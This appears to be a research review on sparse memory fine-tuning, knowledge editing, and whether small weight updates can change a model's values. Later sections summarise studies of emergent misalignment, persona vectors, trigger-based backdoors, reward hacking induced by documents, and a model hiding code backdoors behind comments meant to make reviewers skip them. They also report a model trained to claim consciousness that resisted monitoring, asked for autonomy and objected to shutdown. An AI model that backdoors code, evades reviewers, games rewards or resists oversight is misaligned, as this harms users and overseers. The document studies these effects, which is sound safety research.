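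| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |

Training every row that a prompt reads did the most damage, lowering the score on unrelated CounterFact prompts by 20 points. This matches what Lin and colleagues found when they trained every slot that a batch read. Restricting the changes to the subject's name removed nearly all of this damage, even with naive training. EngramEdit's advantage over that version is that it learns the edits better. On CounterFact, much of this advantage comes from the extra wordings, since naive training with the same wordings reached 90.7. On ZsRE, solving for all the edits together matters more. Without this step, EngramEdit's score on the edited prompts fell from 97.3 to 57.4.

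Removing the penalty on frequently read rows lowered the score on unrelated CounterFact prompts only from 85.2 to 84.7. The choice of which rows to edit mattered far more, as allowing changes to the vectors of single tokens lowered that score to 74.6. Editing only the four-token rows gave the highest score on unrelated prompts, 87.4, but the edits then succeeded on only 57.8 percent of unseen wordings.

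The ZsRE results are less reassuring than the paper's summary that unrelated knowledge is "largely preserved". In a separate analysis of the first 2,000 edits, the model kept about 87 percent of the unrelated answers that it had given correctly before. Four methods that edit ordinary weights kept more, so confining changes to a few rows did not by itself give the best retention. The most conservative of the four lost very little, but it also learned little, scoring 58.0 on the edited questions.

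Cai and colleagues continued both experiments to 5,000 edits. On CounterFact, the average score across six general language tasks stayed above 96 percent of its original value, though each task had only 100 examples. Scores fell most on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, possibly because the model can read different changed rows for each sentence.

They also counted collisions, which nobody has done for memory layers. The 5,000 edits changed 22,778 rows, fewer than five per fact, and only 285 of these rows served more than one fact. About 9 percent of the facts shared a row with another fact, and 48 of the 49 failed edits were in this group. The pattern was similar for unrelated prompts after 2,000 edits. Of the 17,534 prompts that the model had answered correctly before, it got 567 wrong, and it read at least one changed row for 92 percent of those.

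The low collision count depends partly on how EngramEdit stores its changes. It keeps a separate list of updates, indexed by the exact phrase, and adds them to whatever the original table returns, so two phrases that share a row in the original table don't share an update. Writing directly into the table, as the all-tokens version of naive training did, would bring back those accidental collisions. The slots of a memory layer have no phrases attached to them, so their updates can't be indexed this way.

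### Adding new weights and freezing the old ones

Another way to avoid overwriting earlier updates is to leave them alone and give each new one its own weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, compared two ways of doing this in the feed-forward networks of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They call one "Synaptic". It adds a LoRA-style low-rank matrix to each existing weight matrix. The other, "Structural", widens the network with new hidden units:

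new output = old output + D[(Ux) ⊙ silu(Gx)]

where U, G and D are small new matrices and x is the incoming vector. Either way, training for each edit changes only the weights added for that edit and freezes everything else, including the weights from earlier edits.

For every new fact, the model first answers questions with the fact in its prompt. The updated model then learns to give the same answers without it. Zhang and colleagues measure learning as the share of the prompt's benefit that remains once the fact is gone, and retention as the share of the original score that the model keeps on general tests. After 50 edits in a row, the results were:

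| Method | Benefit kept (%) | General performance kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New hidden units (Structural) | 88.9 | 99.8 |
| Low-rank additions (Synaptic) | 80.6 | 97.2 |
| ROME | 28.5 | not compared here |
| AlphaEdit | 22.7 | 96.0 |

AlphaEdit limits each edit to directions that the model hardly uses on a sample of ordinary text. The new hidden units needed about 0.74 million numbers per edit, against 2.73 million for the low-rank additions. With the new units, the model also correctly answered 49 percent of questions that required a further step of inference from the facts, against 31 percent with the low-rank additions. With ROME, AlphaEdit and two other existing methods, 86 to 91 percent of the answers to questions about the edited facts ended in repetition or ran to the length limit. A model's score on general tests can therefore stay high while its answers about the new material deteriorate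 badly.

Zhang and colleagues' most relevant result for sparse updates is that, without replay, the model forgot many earlier facts although the weights that held them had not changed. Replay, a normal part of their method, mixes questions about earlier facts into each new round of training. With it, accuracy on the first 25 facts stayed above 96 percent after 25 further edits. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5 percent with new hidden units and to 8.0 percent with low-rank additions. Every token passes through both the old and new weights, so each later edit changes the vectors that reach the old weights and how later blocks process the old weights' output.

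This shows that frozen weights are not enough to preserve an answer, but it does not show that sparse memory fine-tuning would fail in the same way. If the model reads none of the changed slots when processing a text, the memory layer gives the same output as before, whereas Cortex's new units can respond to every token. Zhang and colleagues did not test a memory layer, and Lin and colleagues did not test replay of earlier facts.

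MoRAM, the method that Lu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Little By Little*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, also adds weights for each new task but lets each input use only a few of them. It starts from the observation that a LoRA update is already a small key-value memory:

BAx = Σᵢ bᵢ(aᵢ · x)

Each row aᵢ of A is a key that scores the input, and the layer adds the corresponding column bᵢ of B in proportion to that score. MoRAM treats each pair as a separate entry. For each new task, it adds a few entries and freezes all the earlier ones. Each input uses only the entries whose keys match it best, so the method needs no separate router, which could become worse at routing old inputs.

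Lu and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, by training it on ten image-recognition tasks in sequence. At the end, MoRAM scored 80.9 percent across the tasks, compared with 79.2 for the next best method and 64.0 for an older one. On image types it had not yet trained on, it scored 63.3, slightly above the original model's 62.4. They also report that MoRAM had the best scores and the least forgetting when they trained three language models on eight language tasks in sequence, but their poster gives no figures for these.

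Adding entries avoids the overwriting in the toy example, but it makes the model grow with every task and allows a different kind of interference. A new entry can match an old input better than the old entries do and take their place among the few that the input uses. Lu and colleagues found that the entries responding to images from the first task stayed the same after later training, so this was not a serious problem over ten tasks. Sparse memory fine-tuning instead keeps its keys and table size fixed, so no new slot can displace an old one, but different updates have to share the existing slots.

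### Undoing an update

Because each step changes a known set of rows, a developer can save those rows before the step and restore them later. For a single fact in Lin and colleagues' setup, this means saving 500 rows of 1,024 numbers, which take about 1 megabyte at two bytes per number, compared with about 2 gigabytes for the whole table. The old rows from all 1,000 facts would take about 1 gigabyte, and those from the Wikipedia run 37 gigabytes, so for long runs it would take less space to save a full copy of the table now and then.

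Undoing the most recent update this way is exact, and so is undoing several updates in reverse order. Undoing an older update is exact only if later ones left its rows alone. In the toy example, training on A and then on B left the shared row at −0.25. Suppose the developer now wants to remove A:

| Method | Shared row | B's own row | Answer to B (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the old contents of A's rows | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
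| Subtract the change that A made | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Train on B alone, from the start | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Neither way of undoing A gives the model that would have existed without it. Putting back the old contents also erases part of B. Subtracting A's change leaves a correction that B's training made only because A was there. Even when the two updates changed no rows in common, B's training may have read rows that A had changed. In that case the developer can restore A's rows exactly, but B's rows will still be slightly different from what they would have been without A.

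Methods that store each update separately make removal easier. After 2,000 edits with EngramEdit, Cai and colleagues switched off the updates for one fact at a time, fewer than five rows on average. Of 5,850 prompts on which the edits had worked, 5,228 went back to the original answer. The rest may include prompts where the model already preferred the new answer before any editing, as it did on about a tenth of the prompts. Switching off the same number of unrelated updates changed none of the 5,850 results. When two facts shared a row, switching it off removed both facts' changes to that row.

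*Engram Injection* (2026) describes a separate bank of removable memories. Deleting the entries for one group of facts reduced the model's recall of them from 98 percent to 1 percent, while recall of the other facts stayed at 97 percent. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) gives each edit its own key. Removing the key restored the model's old answer without disturbing other edits, though the paper shows this only in a small illustrative experiment. Reversing one edit among many in ordinary shared weights is harder. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tries to find the part of the changed matrix that belongs to each edit, on the hypothesis that the edits remain separable if there are not too many.

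### What a log of changed slots can show

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, notes that when a model stores experience in its weights, nobody can delete a single fact like a row in a database, or trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and reverse that update without repeating the training. A log of sparse updates would provide some of these abilities. For each step, it could record the training batch, which slots changed, and their contents before and after.

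An auditor could use such a log to confirm that nothing outside the listed rows had changed, by comparing the model's files before and after the update. The log would also record how much each row had changed and which batch had changed it. If the model later gave a strange answer, the auditor could find the changed slots it had read to produce that answer, restore their old contents and run the model again. This would test whether the changes to those slots caused the answer, similar to the causal test Cai and colleagues ran.

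An auditor can't tell from the slot numbers what a change means. For an EngramEdit update, the auditor could at least list the affected phrases, but memory-layer slots aren't labeled with phrases. The log therefore can't be used to determine which future conversations an update will affect, or whether the training material was true or harmless.

Tracing an answer to one update also gets harder as updates accumulate. After the Wikipedia run, an average slot would have changed 18 times, so a token that read 128 such slots would depend on more than 2,000 changes, which is more than the run's 1,824 steps. If the changes were spread that evenly, an auditor could use the log to rule out very few steps as the source of a strange answer. The auditor would have to test the remaining steps by switching off their updates, separately and in combination, because several updates together can have an effect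 that none has alone.

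## Can a very small update change a model's values?

Learning one fact by sparse memory fine-tuning changes about 0.05 percent of the memory table and none of the model's other weights. It is tempting to conclude that the model's values are safe:

1. The update changes few weights.
2. Therefore it changes few of the model's behaviours.
3. Therefore it does not change the model's values.

The first statement is correct for a single step, although a long run may change much of the table. The other two don't follow from it. The effect of a changed weight depends on how many tokens use it and what it does for them, and a handful of weights can affect nearly everything a model writes. A value can also change when only a few behaviours do, if those are the behaviours that express it.

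### What a changed slot adds to the stream

In the memory layer that Lin and colleagues used, the output for a token with vector x is W₂ᵀ(y ⊙ silu(W₁ᵀx)), where y is the weighted mixture of the stored vectors that the token reads. Suppose training changes the stored vector of slot i by Δvᵢ. The keys and everything before this layer stay frozen, so x, the slot's weight wᵢ and the gate keep their old values. Only the mixture changes, by wᵢΔvᵢ. The token's vector in the residual stream therefore shifts by

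shift = wᵢ × W₂ᵀ(Δvᵢ ⊙ silu(W₁ᵀx))

if the token reads slot i, and by exactly zero if it doesn't. When a token reads several changed slots, their shifts add up.

Take the small table from the lookup example, with the keys (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), where each token reads two slots. Suppose training adds (1, 0) to the stored vector of slot 2:

| Token's vector | Weight of slot 2 | Gate on the first number | Shift in the stream |
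|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.27 | 1.76 | (0.47, 0) |
| (3, 0) | 0.50 | 2.86 | (1.43, 0) |
| (1, 2) | not read | 0.73 | (0, 0) |

The same edit moves the second token three times as far as the first and leaves the third alone.

If the gate were the same for every token, the shift would always point in one direction, W₂ᵀΔvᵢ. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers sometimes add to the residual stream to alter a model's behaviour without training it. A changed slot works much like a steering vector, but only at the tokens that read the slot. Its strength depends on wᵢ, and the gate changes its direction somewhat from token to token.

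Attention in later blocks can pass the shift on to the tokens that follow. If the shift changes a word the model writes, that word becomes part of the input for the rest of the reply.

*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) measured how local such edits are in a model with conditional memory. Li wrote facts about invented users into the memory rows of a 1.2-billion-parameter model and, for comparison, trained LoRA adapters on the same facts. On unrelated text, the adapters more than tripled the model's loss, adding 1.78 bits per byte on average, while the row edits added 0.00005. In a smaller model, Li tracked the residual stream through one sentence. The row edit changed only the vector at the phrase whose rows Li had edited, while the adapter changed every token's vector in every layer. The phrase presumably came at the end of the sentence, since attention would otherwise have carried part of the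 change to later words.

### A low read rate limits only the average

The read rate r of a slot is the share of tokens in some kind of text that read it. Averaged over that text, the effect of changing the slot is

average squared shift = r × average squared shift at the tokens that read the slot

If one token in a million reads the slot, the average shift across tokens is tiny even when the shift at that token is large. The limit Cai and colleagues proved for EngramEdit has the same form. Held-out probes measure something close to this average, which is one reason sparse updates do well on them.

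A small average effect does not limit the effect where the model reads the slot. A model that writes a billion tokens a day would read a slot that it reads once per million tokens about a thousand times a day. Because tokens with similar vectors read the same slots, those reads would cluster in similar passages, perhaps mostly in conversations about one medicine. Many situations that reveal a model's values are similarly rare. Few conversations involve an overdose or a request to mislead an auditor, and a sample of web text would contain hardly any such cases.

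Teaching the model one fact also changes hundreds of slots. Lin and colleagues' model reads an average slot for about one token in 8,000, so in a 500-token reply it would read a set of 500 average slots about 30 times in total. The selection rule favors slots that the model reads less often on ordinary text. But even if it read the chosen slots a hundred times less often than average, it would still read at least one of them in about one reply in four, assuming reads are independent. Most of these reads probably have no noticeable effect, given how little the probe results changed. Still, the share of replies an update can affect is much larger than the share of weights it changes.

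### Broad changes from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case in which training on a narrow task changed a model far outside that task. Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and their colleagues first reported it in February 2025. The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each answer contained only code, with a security flaw that no comment pointed out. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar requests.

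The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They had a second model score each reply for harm and discarded incoherent replies. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or suggesting that a user tired of her husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave none. After fine-tuning, the rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

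Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply but did not make it malicious elsewhere. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content. The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone would have missed most of the change.

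The effect was stronger when the question resembled the training data. When the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code, misaligned answers became more common in every insecure-code model, including some that had shown no misalignment on the plain questions. They also trained models that behaved badly only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. Those experiments changed ordinary weights, but the result is directly relevant to memory layers, since a slot that the model reads only after certain phrases would be a natural place for this kind of conditional change.

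The material in these experiments was narrow, but the updates may not have been small. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o's weights, so the experiments on that model can't show how many weights changed or by how much.

### How few numbers are enough

LoRA adapters allow a direct test of update size, because a developer can choose how many numbers the update contains. A rank-1 LoRA adapter consists of one row a and one column b, and adds b(a · x) to a weight matrix's output for input x. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, the adapter has 4,096 trainable numbers. One step of sparse memory fine-tuning on a single fact changes 512,000 numbers, 125 times as many.

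In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. According to a summary of that work by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner's group tested models as small as half a billion parameters and found that 14-billion-parameter models could give misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while remaining coherent 99 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues do not say that the single rank-1 adapter reached 40 percent.

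Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied the size of the update while keeping the data fixed. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on the insecure-code examples and counted answers that were both coherent and misaligned, as a share of all answers:

| Update | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4 |
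| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | about 0.3 |

The smallest update, a rank-1 adapter, had the broadest effect on the model's behavior. Drake and Eberstadt argue that an adapter this small has too little room to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. Training can more easily strengthen a malicious character the model already has, one who would also write such code, and that character then appears in other contexts. In their account, a larger adapter can learn the narrow skill without strengthening that character.

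This doesn't mean that small updates have broader effects in general. Across the same range of ranks, the rate of misaligned answers stayed flat at about 2 percent or less in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, where the harm is obvious in every example, gave 22 percent misaligned answers in the large model. Some of the results come from a single training run. The experiment undermines the idea that the size of an update alone predicts how far its effects reach, since their reach also depended on the model and the training material.

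*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a compatible result from removing weights instead of adding them. It found that emergent misalignment, a broad tendency, depends on a sparse set of weights. Pruning these weights before fine-tuning led to much less broad misalignment in all three domains tested, yet the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

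### Character traits as directions in the residual stream

A rank-1 adapter adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output of the matrix it modifies. That can be enough to change a model's character because some traits seem to correspond to single directions in the residual stream.

The simplest way to find such a direction is to average the model's internal vectors over replies that show a trait, then subtract the average over replies that don't. Runjin Chen and colleagues used this method in Anthropic's 2025 work on "persona vectors", and found that adding or subtracting these vectors strengthened or weakened the matching trait. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a direction for misalignment in the same way. Steering a normal model along it made the model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them better behaved.

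Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for directions without choosing a trait first. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each internal vector into a few active features out of a large dictionary, here 2.1 million. They then followed four steps:

1. They recorded each feature's average activity on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code.
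2. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the stream of the original model and checked whether misaligned answers increased, keeping incoherent replies to at most 10 percent.
4. They subtracted it in the misaligned models and checked whether misaligned answers decreased.

Ten features passed both checks convincingly. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. They propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones that make such advice more likely. On this account, the misbehaviour spreads because those characters also behave badly in other ways.

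A model's values may also change because an internal feature becomes less active. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, identified the feature whose activity had fallen most in misaligned models. This feature was associated with ordinary helpful advice, and restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1 percent.

Some of these effects are modest. Drake and Eberstadt took the misalignment direction from one Qwen model and inserted it into another with the same pretraining. This made 2.8 percent of answers misaligned, against about 1.1 percent for random directions of the same size. Removing a model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent, so about half of the behaviour did not depend on that direction.

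A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the model's residual stream, and a changed memory slot adds nearly the same kind of vector at the tokens that read it. The depths are similar too, since Lin and colleagues put their memory layer in block 12 of 22 and Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o at its middle layer. So a slot could in principle store a push towards a toxic persona, though this doesn't show that training would put one there.

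### How solid is the effect?

Later work has found emergent misalignment less consistent than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models were more affected. In most cases the models had mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided misalignment and kept over 90 percent of task performance.

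Betley and colleagues had concluded the opposite about stopping early. In a Qwen coding model, the insecure-code and secure-code runs began to differ in their misaligned answers after about 40 steps, while the model was still improving at the narrow task. The two findings may differ because the models, data and tests differ. If misalignment mostly follows overtraining, a single small update is less worrying than a long run on similar material.

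*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect with a single adapter and with adapters throughout the network, but found it brittle. Much of the apparently rapid recovery after training on a few good examples turned out to depend on the length of the replies in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly switch models between misaligned and aligned behaviour. This complicates one of OpenAI's results, in which 120 examples of secure code almost entirely removed the misalignment from GPT-4o. Fast recovery may be real in one setting and an artefact in another. Either way, short training runs moved the models' behaviour in both directions.

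The measurements are uncertain too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites findings that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual test can count a general loss of ability as misalignment. It proposes a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour as well as capability, coherence and refusals, and that pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one.

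These doubts mostly concern how often the effect occurs and how large it is. Several groups have now produced broad changes with small updates, so the argument that small updates shouldn't cause them still fails.

### Why the results may not carry over to memory slots

The adapters and steering vectors in these experiments act on every token. Wang and colleagues added each feature's direction at all token positions, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) did the same in Google's Gemma models. An intervention that points towards a malicious character therefore pushes the model that way at every token of every reply.

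A memory slot acts on few tokens, and sparse memory fine-tuning picks slots that ordinary text rarely reads. If text used all slots equally, the slots changed to learn one fact would supply on average only 0.05 percent of the mixture. A push towards a persona in those slots would have to be very large to match a steering vector on average. The learning pressure also differs. Rank-1 adapters may have spread misalignment because they had no room for anything more specific, whereas the memory layer has hundreds of separate slots where it can store a response to particular words.

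A single sparse update on an ordinary fact probably changes behaviour in unrelated conversations less than an equally effective LoRA update would, and measurements of forgetting support this. The 10.4 percent measured for a rank-1 adapter in the Qwen model is therefore not a forecast for a sparse memory update on the same data. But the protection comes from the slots being rarely read, not from the small number of slots or weights changed, so it weakens when the changed slots are read more often.

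### What would let a few slots act broadly

A very small update could most directly change a model's values through a slot that the model reads in most of its replies as an assistant. Chat models receive each conversation in a fixed format, with special markers that show where a user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Suppose a developer trains on conversations and uses web pages as the background corpus, as Lin and colleagues did. A slot tied to the marker that opens the reply would be read at least once in every training conversation. If the model never read that slot on web pages, the logarithm in the slot's TF-IDF score would be 6.9, the highest possible with 1,000 background batches. The rule would rank the slot alongside those for the new facts and might train it at every step.

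The rule would then have selected the slots that all assistant replies share, because the background made them look unusual. A change to these slots would act at only a few positions in each reply, but it would affect every reply, and attention could carry the effect to all the words that follow. Training could also use a shared slot for whatever the examples have in common, such as their tone or whose interests they favour, because changing that slot lowers the loss on every conversation, while changing a slot for one product's name helps only with that product. Nobody has checked whether memory layers have slots that behave this way. Lin and colleagues trained a base model on plain statements, so the question didn't arise.

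Broad effects could also build up from many rarely read slots. Let aᵢ be how far the change in slot i moves the stream along a persona direction, averaged over the tokens that read the slot and counting its weight and gate. Averaged over all tokens, the movement along that direction is

total push = Σᵢ rᵢaᵢ

where the sum runs over the changed slots. If the aᵢ have mixed signs, they largely cancel. If the training material keeps pushing the same way, they add. After 1,000 facts that each changed 500 new slots, almost half of the mixture would come from changed slots, if text used all slots equally, and the push could be a thousand times as large as after one fact. The question then is whether the training material has a common direction. Flawed advice might well have one, and it is less clear for true statements of fact.

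A third possibility is that the model could behave as before almost everywhere but differently in one kind of conversation, which doesn't require broad reads. Researchers have produced this pattern in ordinary weights, partly by accident. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on three remedies for misalignment that AI developers use. The remedies reduced misalignment, but some of it remained and appeared only in certain contexts, including ones with harmless prompts. A slot's effects depend on context from the start, so a test that samples ordinary questions is likely to miss a change of this type.

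### No direct test on memory layers

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test for emergent misalignment or any other change in values in a model with a memory layer or conditional memory. The studies of sparse memory fine-tuning and EngramEdit tested knowledge and general abilities, and Li tested recall, reasoning over a user's facts, and the loss on unrelated text.

The lack of a released chat model with a large memory layer is not a complete explanation, because emergent misalignment also occurs in base models. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that a Qwen base model trained on insecure code answered every question with code, so the researchers placed their questions inside the code of a small web application. In that setting, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than its chat version, although the researchers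 warn that insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart there.

A low score on the usual questions would not be conclusive either. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests, such as skipping the tests or hard-coding the expected results. The model scored zero on their main misalignment test. But it was more likely than a model trained on honest solutions to give confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, and to remove safety checks that blocked its task.

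## Can learning only facts change a model's values?

Emergent misalignment came from training data that showed bad conduct, whereas the sparse memory fine-tuning experiments taught only facts, which look much safer. The lookup tables that DeepSeek studied mattered far more for recalling facts than for understanding a passage. This suggests that a memory layer might store knowledge without affecting values.

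But learning facts can change how a model behaves. If a shop's model learns that the maker of a kettle has recalled it, the model should stop recommending that kettle. Its values stay the same, because it still puts the customer's safety first. Other factual texts can have a larger effect. Facts about the model itself may change what it takes itself to be, and documents about how AI systems act may teach it to act the same way.

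### A new fact and an unchanged goal

Researchers often teach a model a claim by synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training it on invented documents that treat the claim as true. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) started with a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds and broke that description into key facts. A language model listed the kinds of document that might mention each fact, then wrote and revised many documents of those kinds. In most experiments, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, on 40,000 of these documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text. They count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many contexts.

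Training instilled most of the claims, including false news events, but the most absurd ones only partly. After training on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, Haiku used the cubic law to solve physics problems, but it chose the correct law when shown both and asked which was true.

In another experiment, a system prompt instructed the model to hide a backdoor in the code it wrote for users. The researchers also trained the model on the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model nearly always tried to insert a backdoor, and after the training it sometimes placed such a comment above its code. The goal came from the prompt, and the new claim changed only how the model pursued it. The model used the claim even though it judged it false when asked directly. Putting the claim in the prompt also worked without the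 training.

A false fact can cause harm in this way without any change in values. A model that tries to protect patients but has learned the wrong dose of a drug will give dangerous advice. One way to tell a false belief from changed values is to put the right dose in the prompt and see whether the advice improves. This test can fail because a model with good values might still reject the correction. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that beliefs learned from synthetic documents often survived direct challenges and long reasoning.

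Wang and colleagues also looked for side effects on safety. They taught Haiku false instructions for dangerous tasks, such as making ricin, so that anyone who got past its refusals would receive useless answers. Its score on HarmBench, a safety test that uses harmful requests, fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and the researchers describe its safety profile as roughly the same. But an automated attack that had failed on the original model now succeeded. The false instructions may have caused this, since they deal with requests that the model should refuse.

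### Facts about the model itself

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, normally denies being conscious. *Consciousness Cluster* trained it on 600 short questions and answers in which it claims to be conscious and to have feelings, while still identifying as an AI. The researchers then tested it on 20 preferences that the training data did not mention. The model now sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to humans monitoring its reasoning, and asked for more autonomy. Models trained to make other claims about themselves, such as being a toaster, served as controls.

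Some of its actions changed too. When a simulated colleague invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, it sometimes openly added clauses that limited the monitoring. It did this only when the prompt asked for its own contribution. It kept helping with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and the researchers consider it largely aligned. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions but less. A system prompt telling the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had a much stronger effect than the training, so the trained model may be playing a role the original could already play.

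Facts can also suggest an identity without naming it. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Jan Betley and colleagues (December 2025) wrote 90 answers to personal questions, all matching Adolf Hitler's biography. On its own, each answer, such as a taste for Wagner's music, is harmless and doesn't identify him. After training on them, the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. In a milder case, they trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

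They also trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator in the second film. When told in a prompt that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the villain's malevolent goals. The training data contained neither the trigger nor those goals, so a reviewer who read every example would have found nothing to object to. The model inferred both from what it already knew about the films.

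### Documents that describe a way of acting

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in training by breaking the intent of a request, for example by rigging the test that grades a program. In a preliminary 2025 study at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested whether merely reading about this behaviour makes it more common. One set of synthetic documents describes a world in which Claude always hacks rewards when it can, and another a world in which it never does. Neither set contains a demonstration. The researchers then gave pretrained models tasks that tempted them to cheat:

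| Model | Reward hacking before (%) | After "Claude always does" (%) | After "Claude never does" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in a series | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Haiku | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |

The second-largest model in the series did not hack more after the first set of documents, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The smallest model did not hack less after the second set, which they attribute to its trouble staying on task.

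The first set of documents states that Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit, which is a fact about what works, and that Claude aims to maximize its reward above all else, which is a claim about the model itself. The documents' many descriptions of cheating could also teach the behavior directly. The experiment can't separate these causes, but a new belief about what works is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the largest model, the share of replies that reasoned explicitly about maximizing reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 percent, so the model's apparent aim had also changed.

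Normal training as an assistant removed most of the effect. With a simplified version that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model that had read about cheating tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09 percent of programming tasks, versus 0.02 percent for the baseline. Realistic versions removed this difference and nearly all of the increase in deception. Small increases in milder reward hacking remained, though some may be noise. In a separate experiment, ordinary training seemed to erase the reward-seeking reasoning, but once the researchers rewarded hacking, it came back more strongly in the models that had read about cheating, so the documents had left a tendency that the usual tests didn't show.

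Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied such text from the start of training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by another 50 billion of mostly higher-quality data. For two of the models, about 1 percent of the text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. For another, they filtered out most text about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one:

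| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents (%) | Other scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about good conduct had a large effect that carried over to scenarios they did not cover. Adding them only during the final 10 percent of training gave most of the benefit. The documents about bad conduct had a small effect that did not carry over. The models then received identical training as assistants. When a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about good conduct still chose the misaligned action only 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about bad conduct also did better than the ordinary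 one, although Tice and colleagues report that other ways of adding such documents left a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

These scores come from multiple-choice questions, not from actions. The researchers also wrote roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for every scenario in the first column, so that column partly measures how well the models learned those documents. The second column is better evidence that documents describing behavior can change a model's general tendencies.

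### What fact edits do to ethical behaviour

Knowledge editing methods such as ROME resemble sparse updates more closely than training on thousands of documents does. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used several editing methods to change models with 7 billion parameters one fact at a time. Scores on two safety tests fell as the edits accumulated, and they conclude that even a few dozen edits can compromise safety.

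That conclusion is hard to separate from general damage to the models. Most methods preserved the models' abilities for fewer than 20 edits, and after 10,000 edits the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters. Editing harmed all abilities about equally. One safety test gives multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and the other asks the model to label text as toxic or not, so neither measures how the model behaves. Many methods improved these scores at 100 edits. *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (2024) introduced a more direct test, a set of sensitive and unethical questions called NicheHazardQA, out of concern that edits distort knowledge beyond the edited fact.

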